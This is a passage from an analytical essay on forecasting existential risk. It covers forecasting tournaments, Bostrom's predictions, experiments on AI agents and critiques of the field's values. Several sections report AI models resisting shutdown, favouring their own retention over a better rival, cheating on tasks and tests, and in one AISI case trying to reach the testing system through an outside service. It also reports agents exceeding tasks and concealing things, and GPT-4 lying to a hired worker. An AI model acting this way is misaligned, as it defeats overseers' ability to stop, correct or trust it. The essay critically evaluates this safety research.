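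Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished problems that need only hard work from problems that need a new idea. Managers can often predict when the first kind will be finished. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and they asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. Nobody in 2014 could have predicted that date by extrapolating a trend, but steady work on larger computers and better training seems to have produced machines that can supply some of the ideas. The distinction between work and insight is therefore less useful for forecasting than it seemed.

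The study also includes one large set of ten-year forecasts. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions about technology in 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 judgements, allowing Kurzweil two extra years. They rated 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest. In his own review, Kurzweil had counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive because many of the statements were very specific, but here too they had no simple method to compare it with.

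A journalist later reported that Armstrong's research suggested philosophers had predicted AI more accurately than sociologists or even computer scientists, but neither study ranks the professions by accuracy, and Dreyfus was one philosopher in a handful of famous cases. When a reader questioned the report, Armstrong said he would instead have said that there were some good philosophical arguments about AI, while predictions of dates seemed to have no sound basis. His example was the argument that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself, which came from Steve Omohundro, whose expertise is in mathematics and machine learning.

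### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most of the people in these studies had little reason to test their views against anyone else's. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to give forecasters a reason to do so with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages designed to make them explain their forecasts as well as state them. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the hope that combining superforecasters' skill with experts' knowledge would produce agreement on good estimates.

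Prizes were difficult to design because an organiser can reward accuracy on questions that will soon have answers, but not on questions about extinction in 2100. For distant questions, the institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Predicting those forecasts requires knowing what other people think, which is useful only if their opinions are a good guide to the truth.

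The institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and its comments give these median probabilities for events by 2100. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
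| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Participants who gave a high figure for one danger tended to give high figures for the others, so the estimates partly reflect a general view of how dangerous the world is. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times more likely than an engineered disease to cause extinction, whereas Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 30 times that from nuclear war.

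The experts weren't typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about extinction. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

Months of argument did little to change either side's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result that might embarrass them was due soon. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how worried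 the other participants were.

The tournament's format may be partly to blame. In the comments on the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details in the meantime. Team members mostly knew one another only by anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to arrange calls and doubted that people could settle such complicated questions in comment threads.

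The institute's next experiment, reported in 2024, gave a smaller group a better chance to agree. It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical of the danger. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They spent weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the gap between them. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm and the worried group 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon such harm might come. The experiment was published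 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to that result and the results on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In July 2026 AFP reported in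 *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores at that year's Olympiad.

The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 320,000 tonnes and the experts' 600,000.

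Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. Rules like these do well over a period when most things change slowly and most of the rare events on the list don't happen, whether or not the world ends soon afterwards.

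The institute had hoped to use accuracy on near-term questions to decide whose long-term estimates to trust. It found almost no correlation between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their long-term estimates for any of the risks, so the result gives no reason to prefer either low or high estimates of extinction. The test was also limited, because it used only 38 questions and the participants' scores didn't differ greatly. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post, argues that the tournament's distant forecasts are closer to opinion polls than to predictions. That seems fair for extinction, because nobody has yet shown that any group is good at forecasting it.

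Short-term forecasting skill can still last when the same knowledge remains useful. Tetlock's proliferation specialists were ahead at five years and still ahead at 25. By that reasoning, a record of forecasting AI should count for more than a record of forecasting elections. The tournament's experts did better than its superforecasters on all four AI results, and gave almost four times as much probability to the Olympiad gold medal. But rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so they aren't separate confirmations.

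People can also expect fast progress without expecting disaster. The experts in the institute's 2026 survey thought a catastrophe more likely if AI advanced quickly, so people whose low estimates depended on slow progress should raise them. People who already expected AI to advance quickly and thought engineers could control it have much less reason to change their minds. The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030.

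### Bostrom's forecasts and AI in 2026

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), written before FHI existed, Bostrom estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. If computers kept improving at the usual rate, he wrote, they would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. The fastest supercomputers passed those figures in 2005 and 2018, both within his ranges. As in Albright's study, a long-established trend in computing led to accurate forecasts. But the hardware was ready long before the software, and in 2018 the best language models still couldn't reliably write a coherent page.

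Nick Bostrom was too cautious about the board game Go. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he observed that Go programs were improving by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017. Progress was faster than the trend implied because DeepMind used a new method, the kind of change Popper thought nobody could foresee.

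Nick Bostrom's most important forecast, made in 1997, was that superintelligence would probably arrive within 40 years. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The AI of late 2026 doesn't meet that definition, but the forecast period has more than ten years left. Fifteen years after his forecast, the most-cited AI researchers in his survey gave only even odds of human-level machines by 2050, and progress since then has been closer to his expectations than to theirs.

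Three forecasts by one person don't establish that he had a reliable method, and the successful one about hardware continued a trend that many engineers were following.

Because people disagree about what counts as artificial general intelligence, the tournament's organisers asked a related question: whether Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. After the progress of the past four years, 1% looks much too low. The wording gives the question a clear answer, but forecasters have to predict one philosopher's judgement as well as the technology.

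## Experiments on AI systems

When Geist reviewed *Superintelligence* in 2015, he had to judge Bostrom's argument by programs from the 1950s to the 1980s. Nobody had yet built an AI agent that could work for hours on an open-ended task, so nobody could test whether one would stop when told to. Companies now sell such agents, and researchers can use them to test parts of the argument.

### What Bostrom claimed

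Bostrom distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which help it reach the final ones. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would tend to share several instrumental ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. For example, a machine that plays chess and a machine that designs bridges would both fail at their tasks if someone switched them off.

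Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the thesis combines the claim that survival and power would help an agent reach many different goals with the claim that agents will pursue them. The first claim is close to a matter of logic, but the second doesn't follow from it, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad gives himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

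The claim about behaviour can be tested. Experiments would support it if agents resisted being switched off across many different tasks, even when they knew the request to stop was genuine, and resisted more as they became better at planning. It would lose support if capable agents reliably stopped when asked, whatever their task. No single result could refute it, because Bostrom wrote only of "many" agents and had in mind machines far more capable than today's.

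### Asking agents to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown and went on answering in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions also told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate dropped to 2% when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over every other.

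A team at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be erased. A system that valued its own survival should have resisted more after learning this, so conflicting instructions probably caused much of the original resistance.

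To reduce this kind of confusion, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, let agents ask for a signature check that showed whether a request to stop came from their authorised operator. They inserted the request at ten different points in recordings of agents doing programming work and looked at how the agent under test responded. The request came in six forms, from a plain order to a notice that the budget was nearly spent. Seven models, each tested on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, produced 63,000 results.

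Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, had the highest failure rate, at 11.7%. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

Without the signature check, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of tests on one set of tasks, and Qwen in 47.5%. With the check, Fable 5's rate fell to 0%. But an agent may be right to ignore an unsigned message, because anyone could hide a false instruction in a file. When Biyani and colleagues planted 32 fake requests in files and data, Fable 5 obeyed one and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. The version with the check also told agents that they could stop, so clearer instructions may explain part of the improvement.

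In the developers' sessions, six in ten failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, which makes them harder to dismiss. They made up a little under 1% of all tests in that setting. The most common reason agents gave in these sessions was that the task came first. Bostrom's thesis predicts this, since an agent that has stopped can't finish its work. But nearly a fifth of the failures in these sessions look like slips, because the agent agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone stopping.

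Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The estimates were about 0.95 or higher for the programming benchmarks and 0.79 for the developers' sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The results from the developers' sessions are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary behaviour.

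The experiment covers only goals given in the prompt, not goals a model might have acquired in training. It would also miss an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who took part in the debate over Masrani's essays, co-wrote the paper. He had earlier published a theorem about when agents would resist shutdown, so he has worked on both the conceptual argument and the test.

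### Judging one's own replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested whether the advice models give shows self-preservation. They told a model that it was the system in use, showed it test scores on which a rival did slightly better, and asked whether to switch. Then they showed it the same scores but told the model it was the rival. A model that decides on the scores alone should give the same answer both times.

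The researchers counted how often a model favoured keeping the old system when in the role of that system, but favoured replacing it when in the role of the new one. Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. Chance doesn't explain the result, because random answers would have produced the opposite pattern just as often, and that pattern was extremely rare.

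Swapping the roles is a good control, but it can't distinguish a drive to survive from a habit of arguing for whichever side the prompt assigns, because either would produce a high score.

The effect of reasoning also fits poorly with instrumental convergence. Migliarini and colleagues found that one model's rate fell from 70% with little reasoning to 38% with a lot, and another's rose from 42% to 86% when they turned its reasoning off. If the bias came from working out that survival is useful, more reasoning should have increased it.

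### Cheating on tasks

Bostrom's argument starts from the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what people want. Developers often train a model by rewarding it for passing an automatic check, and the model may learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%. Several other models, including Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates in double figures. Even a low rate matters if an agent has many opportunities to cheat. An agent with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each of 100 occasions would have about a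 55% chance of cheating at least once.

Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, which is run by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, the rate was 11% for Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Neither figure is a model's general rate of cheating, because each set of scenarios creates different incentives to cheat.

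*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time in cybersecurity tests, although nobody had prompted the models to do so. More capable models didn't try noticeably more or less often. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model tried to reach the institute's testing system through an outside service. When the researchers asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

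These results strongly support the first step of Bostrom's argument, that a machine can meet a goal as literally stated in ways nobody wanted. They are much weaker evidence that a machine would seek power. An agent that looks up an answer is taking a shortcut to finish its task, and needn't have any plan beyond that.

Gray Swan argues that cheating on small tasks "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher". Some evidence supports this. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming and then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. When it began to cheat, its results on six other tests of misbehaviour got worse. But the documents made cheating more likely, and none of the tests involved an attempt to take over the world.

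METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. Nobody has counted the comparable tasks on which nothing went wrong, so the catalogue can't show how often such incidents happen.

### The comparison with ape language

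Twelve researchers at AISI had already warned against reading too much into such findings. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) examined research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want an AI system to have. The paper compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Later the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had prompted the signs without realising it. Nim also seemed to sign almost at random until he got what he wanted.

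Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has relied too much on anecdotes like the one about the swan. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. But a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model.

Critics also object to missing control conditions. In one study, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. The researchers warned governments that models might hide their abilities, but the result could equally show that models follow instructions.

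A threatening story can also make an ordinary result look sinister. If a prompt tells a model to finish its problems at all costs and also to shut down, the model has to break one instruction. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better, where nobody would see wavering between the two as a threat to humanity.

Finally, they criticise words such as "pretending" and "willing" for implying beliefs and desires that the experiments don't establish. Playing a role in an experiment doesn't make a model likely to act that way elsewhere, just as playing a gangster doesn't make an actor likely to commit crimes.

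Some newer work does better. Biyani and colleagues report rates instead of striking examples, Migliarini and colleagues change only the model's role, and AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying intent to deceive. But Migliarini and colleagues still write that models "fabricate" costs to avoid replacement, which their test cannot show.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers accepted much of this but defended tests meant to find faults. The researcher argued that if a company claims its model always follows the rules, a single counterexample refutes the claim, even without a control group. That is correct, and Popper would have agreed, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the fault occurs. The researcher also thought mental terms were appropriate for the character a model plays, because users deal with that character. This seems reasonable for safety, since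 a model that deletes a file does the same damage whether or not mental terms describe it accurately.

Summerfield and colleagues don't rule out scheming, now or in future systems. They reject the suggestion that the severity of the possible consequences justifies accepting weaker evidence for it. This is compatible with Price's principle, because the size of a disaster affects when people should act but not how likely the disaster is.

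### Thorstad on the step to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that a catastrophe requires much more than instrumental convergence. Agents would have to pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, for example, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world.

A common argument is that developers will build misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to humans losing control, or value something else so highly that this no longer mattered. He finds nothing close to this in the standard examples, such as a simple program that was supposed to water tomatoes but learned to put a bucket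 over its head so that it saw no dry ones.

He adds that language models understand moral rules. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible reasons. But one conversation is the kind of anecdote that Summerfield and colleagues warn against, and understanding a rule doesn't guarantee following it. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway.

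The mathematical version of the argument comes from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified case, an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the agent values all ten states differently, switching off is best in only one in ten of the possible arrangements of those values. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that actions which keep more options open are best under most arrangements of an agent's values.

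Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces the off state with 100 harmless ones, in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting, one of the harmless states is best in 100 out of 109 arrangements, so most agents would choose to count sheep for ever. If that is true, the danger is easy to remove. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see that the 100 states are much the same, then counting arrangements is a poor way to predict what agents do.

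His deeper objection is that training doesn't shuffle an agent's values at random. Someone raised to help old ladies across the road doesn't avoid robbing them by luck, even though many crimes are possible. This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. But training can also push values in a bad direction, as it does when it rewards a model for passing a check dishonestly, so the experiments on cheating are better evidence for concern than the theorem.

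Thorstad gives four reasons why Schlatter's experiment doesn't show that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Nobody was in danger, the researchers used only one kind of task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions removed it. The study by Biyani and colleagues, published four months later, partly addresses the objections about the single task and the single model. None of the seven models complied in every scenario, though three accounted for most of the failures. But those tests didn't involve serious harm either, and most of the resistance again disappeared when the request was clear.

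Thorstad also observes that if an agent cares even moderately about people, it should take an urgent request to stop as a sign that continuing may do great harm. The request therefore gives it a new reason to obey. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't care about people at all, but he thinks those who expect such agents need to give reasons for expecting them.

His criticism shows that the leading arguments don't prove their conclusion, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. He also sets a demanding standard by asking whether a wide range of agents would seek that much power, when one sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

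### Where the experiments stop

Researchers can now measure how often agents satisfy a goal in unintended ways and how often they continue after a genuine request to stop. They can also test whether such behaviour increases with capability, but the results so far conflict. The most capable models resisted most in Schlatter's first test, but GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 were among the most compliant in the later one, and AISI found no clear trend in cheating. Differences in training may matter more than capability.

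The significance of a low rate of disobedience depends on whether the failures are random. If an agent randomly ignores 1% of requests to stop, an operator who asks three times will be ignored all three times only about once in a million attempts, but if something about the situation causes the failures, asking again won't help. Biyani and colleagues inserted only one request per test, so they can't tell which is true, but the situation clearly has some effect. In the developers' sessions, Qwen ignored 18.2% of plain orders to stop, three times its average there.

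Further experiments could narrow the gap. Biyani and colleagues suggest letting agents influence whether anyone asks them to stop, and testing models deliberately trained to have bad goals. Evaluators can also check whether a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, which the forecasters in the 2024 experiment wanted to know. Each test would cover only part of the danger, much as Weinberg's engineers could test a valve but not observe how often whole reactors fail catastrophically.

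No experiment has shown the later steps of the argument, such as an AI system acquiring a lasting goal of its own for which it would sacrifice humanity, or defeating a determined effort by people to stop it. Researchers might one day find such a goal in a model under safe conditions, but they can't safely test whether a superintelligent system would keep control permanently. Any probability for that step has to come from argument and judgement.

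## The charge that the field is politics

When nobody can test a claim, people have to rely on someone's judgement, so it matters whose judgement it is. In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at FHI, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that research on existential risk depended too much on the values of a small and unusual group. They still called the study of global catastrophes vital. They published a revised version of the paper in 2024.

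### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp named the field's dominant framework the techno-utopian approach. They think it rests on three beliefs:

- transhumanism, which here means that technologically altered humans or digital minds could have far better lives than ours;
- total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so that adding happy people makes the world better;
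- strong longtermism, which in some situations puts effects on the distant future first.

Someone who holds all three beliefs will see a vast population of happy digital minds as the greatest good within reach, and its loss as the greatest disaster. Cremer and Kemp admit that many writers hold only some of these beliefs. They present the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model like "capitalism", which describes many economies that differ in detail. This makes their criticism hard to apply to any one person. An FHI researcher who rejects total utilitarianism can fairly say that the criticism doesn't apply to them, even if they use definitions that a total utilitarian wrote.

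To show that the beliefs are unusual, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men. That survey covered only people who had joined the association, so it doesn't measure who agrees with its ideas. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept them.

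### One future under two definitions

In 2013 Bostrom revised his definition of existential risk to cover the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its "potential for desirable future development". One way to lose that potential is never to reach technological maturity, by which he meant roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature.

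Cremer and Kemp test this definition on a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Suppose it always has 10 billion people, keeps today's medicine and never leaves the Earth. Nobody has died out, but by Bostrom's definition an existential catastrophe has happened, because humanity has permanently stopped short of maturity. The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction:

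| Future | Human extinction? | Existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone this century | Yes | Yes |
| A fair, stable society never advances or leaves the Earth | No | Yes |
| A worldwide tyranny lasts for ever | No | Yes |
| Digital minds gradually replace humans and flourish | Yes | No |
| A war kills half of humanity and the survivors fully recover | No | No |

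Cremer and Kemp say the definition treats extinction in a nuclear war and the stable society as morally equivalent. The definition alone doesn't imply this, since two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad. But for a total utilitarian, Bostrom's estimates of future population come close to implying it. Over a billion years, the stable society would contain about 10¹⁷ lives of a century each. By his 2003 figures, the Virgo Supercluster could hold 10⁴⁵ simulated lives in the same time. The stable society would therefore contain about one in 10²⁸ of the possible lives, so on this view it would be hardly better than extinction.

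Someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway would see no catastrophe there. No discovery about viruses or computers could settle this disagreement, so Cremer and Kemp are right that the definition contains a value judgement.

Part of the dispute is factual, though. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that if people gave up further technology, natural disasters would eventually destroy them. He estimates the natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, so a society no better protected than our ancestors could expect to last about a million years, a thousandth of the time in the example. Cremer and Kemp reply that people could develop defences against asteroids and volcanoes without also developing every dangerous invention. That seems reasonable, but it means their stable society would probably need some new technology to survive for so long.

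### Leaving "potential" undefined

Ord's definition looks more neutral. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and doesn't say which futures fulfil that potential. He wants people to reduce the risks first and then spend a long time deciding together what future they want, a stage he calls the Long Reflection.

Cremer and Kemp object that people can't identify threats to their potential until they know what that potential is. They accept that this matters little for an asteroid, which would remove almost every future anyone wants. It matters more when avoiding one loss could cause another. A permanent ban on advanced AI might prevent extinction, but it would rule out the future a transhumanist hopes for. Nobody can decide whether to impose such a ban without some view of what the future is for, and governments can't postpone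 the decision until after the Long Reflection.

They also think Ord's apparent neutrality hides his values. He counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, and they say that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not find a future without industry abhorrent. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that a future in which 48.6% of children die young is abhorrent. This is a strong objection to a world that has lost modern medicine, but it doesn't apply to the stable society, which still has modern medicine.

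Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's definition to Ord's because it lets readers see Bostrom's values and reject them. The complaint that researchers present values as findings is therefore weaker against Bostrom's papers than against a newspaper that reports Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, a mistake Cremer and Kemp say journalists often make.

### Separating extinction from its ethics

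Their main proposal is to divide the subject into four:

- extinction ethics, which asks whether and why human extinction would be bad;
- existential ethics, which asks what kinds of society are good, now and in the distant future;
- the study of what could cause a global catastrophe;
- the study of what could cause human extinction.

The last two suit scientific methods, and people who disagree about ethics could use the results. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of extinction this century at 3% and the chance of permanent stagnation without extinction at 5%. If the analyst publishes both numbers instead of only the 8% total, readers can decide which to count, and one who sees nothing wrong with stagnation can ignore the 5%.

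The proposal resembles Bostrom's 1997 rule that forecasters should keep values out of their predictions. FHI sometimes followed that rule. It asked about extinction in its 2008 survey, and its researchers' upper limit on natural risk applied only to extinction. Neither result depends on transhumanism or total utilitarianism.

Some value judgements would remain. A researcher has to choose which dangers to study and how much evidence is enough to publish a warning. Even defining "extinction" means deciding whether digital descendants count as survivors. Cremer and Kemp agree that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and ask researchers to state their assumptions.

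### Hazards and remedies

Cremer and Kemp also think the field assesses risk badly. Most of its best-known books list hazards, such as asteroids, engineered diseases and AI, and discuss whether each could kill everyone. Specialists in disaster reduction also ask how many people are exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and what harm the response might do. A moderate volcanic eruption, for instance, could do far more damage than expected for its size if it cut off important trade routes or communications.

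One proposal for cooling the planet is to have aircraft spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere. This might seem fairly safe on its own, but if a war stopped the flights for years, the warming that the particles had masked would return very quickly. An analyst who studied the war and the cooling scheme separately would miss this danger.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the search for a single cause of extinction also favours speculative dangers. Researchers have a lot of evidence about climate change, which limits the stories they can tell about it. They have much less about future AI, so they find it easier to imagine a complete route to extinction and harder to rule one out. This is a good reason to distrust a ranking that depends on how complete each story seems. But a lack of evidence doesn't make a danger small, and experiments on AI systems since 2021 have provided some of the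 missing evidence.

Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field treats new technology as almost unstoppable. Its writers often recommend developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, and give less attention to bans. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A treaty banned its hostile use in 1976, and this seems to have discouraged further research. The comparison with AI is imperfect because companies can make a great deal of money from AI. Still, parts of the field later took up the idea of halting development. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, recount that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from new technology, called for a six-month pause in training AI.

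A remedy can also be dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered what would happen if somebody invented a technology that by default destroyed civilisation, such as a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could make. He described a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials send police or drones when they see a threat. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring dictator could use such an argument. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This correlation doesn't show that the powers caused the deaths, since the governments that claim them may also be worse at rescuing people.

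Bostrom's argument was conditional, and describing a policy isn't the same as wanting it. But he added that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented the technology, so governments would have to set up the surveillance without knowing whether they would ever need it. Nordmann's complaint about an "if" that turns into a "then" fits this advice better than Bostrom's sentence about AI in 2050.

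### Who does the research

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, measured how narrow the field is. They searched a large database of publications for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", found 3,437 documents, and grouped them by the references they shared. Screening left 1,105 documents to review. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60% of the publications. About 75% of authors were men, and none of the ten most prolific were women.

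Kemp co-wrote the study, but the team published its data and code, so anyone can check the counts. The method has other weaknesses. Software guessed each author's gender from a first name, and the search missed relevant work that used neither phrase. Men also outnumber women in science generally, so the 75% doesn't show how much of the imbalance is specific to this field.

Some of the results are evidence against the field having a single outlook. Climate change was the second-largest topic, close behind AI, although the search probably returned some climate papers that use "existential" more loosely than Bostrom does. One of the two most prolific authors was Seth Baum, who has often criticised the field's methods.

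In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities through which people who worry about AI spread and develop their ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. By then the same community has shaped the student's friendships, career and beliefs about AI.

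Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth without comparing it with others. Economists and climate scientists also recruit students, give career advice and award prizes, so these activities alone don't show that anything is wrong. The study is more useful for judging how much the community's agreement counts as evidence, since people who learned to worry about AI from the same book and forum didn't reach that view independently.

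The separation from other researchers is partly deliberate. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* observes that people worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) tried to measure the gap between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as biased decisions. They mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same group, significantly more than in randomly rearranged versions of the network.

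That figure probably overstates how far apart the two camps are. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords such as those in standard surveys of each subject, and 51% of the authors with at least two papers used keywords from both lists. The study also left out preprints, which many AI researchers use to publish quickly.

Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, with at least two of the three reviewers reading each one. Almost none discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI depends on, which is a serious gap in any forecast of how fast AI will improve. The reviewers also argue that exact-looking probabilities make their authors seem authoritative, though they inferred this from the papers and didn't test it on readers. Their review left out *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, the books that most influenced the debate,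 because it covered only peer-reviewed papers.

### Who pays for it

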